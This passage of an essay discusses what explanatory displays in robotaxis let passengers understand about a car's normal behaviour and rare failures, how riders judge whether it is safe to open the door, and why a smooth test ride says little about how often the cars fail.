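The company would record almost the same number of stops with either display, and passengers might rate both equally comfortable. The displays differ in the rare failures, which passengers can recognise only if they know what the car normally does. These figures assume ideal learning, and a real display would probably do some of both. Knowing what the car normally does also doesn't help in a failure that is over in two seconds, because a car asked to pull over does not brake at once.

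Getting out safely requires knowledge that boxes don't provide. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, passengers who need to open the robotaxi's door themselves touch an icon in a lower corner of the touchscreen. They can learn this from a short briefing, but judging whether the car has finished moving is harder. If it stops in the middle lane at a junction for an ambulance, a passenger who thinks it has broken down may open the door into traffic. Showing a planned path that continues beyond the junction, or a message that the car is waiting for an ambulance, could prevent this. Passengers should also know whether the car will warn them about a cyclist passing the door, because those who wrongly assume it will may not look.

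Passengers also judge the technology as voters, as jurors and when friends ask whether it is safe. Many people have already ridden in robotaxis. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports that Apollo Go, a robotaxi service in several Chinese cities, had provided 17 million rides by November 2025. Passengers can form opinions about robotaxis without understanding how the vehicle plans its movements, but a false impression of how reliable the vehicles are affects people who never chose to ride, including pedestrians.

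Lindemann and colleagues suggest that a test ride with an explanatory display might convey a car's reliability to sceptics better than statistics about test miles. The ride might well persuade more of them, but they would learn almost nothing from it about rare failures. If cars hit somebody once in every 10,000 rides, nearly every test ride would go smoothly, but the cars would hit about 1,700 people over 17 million rides.
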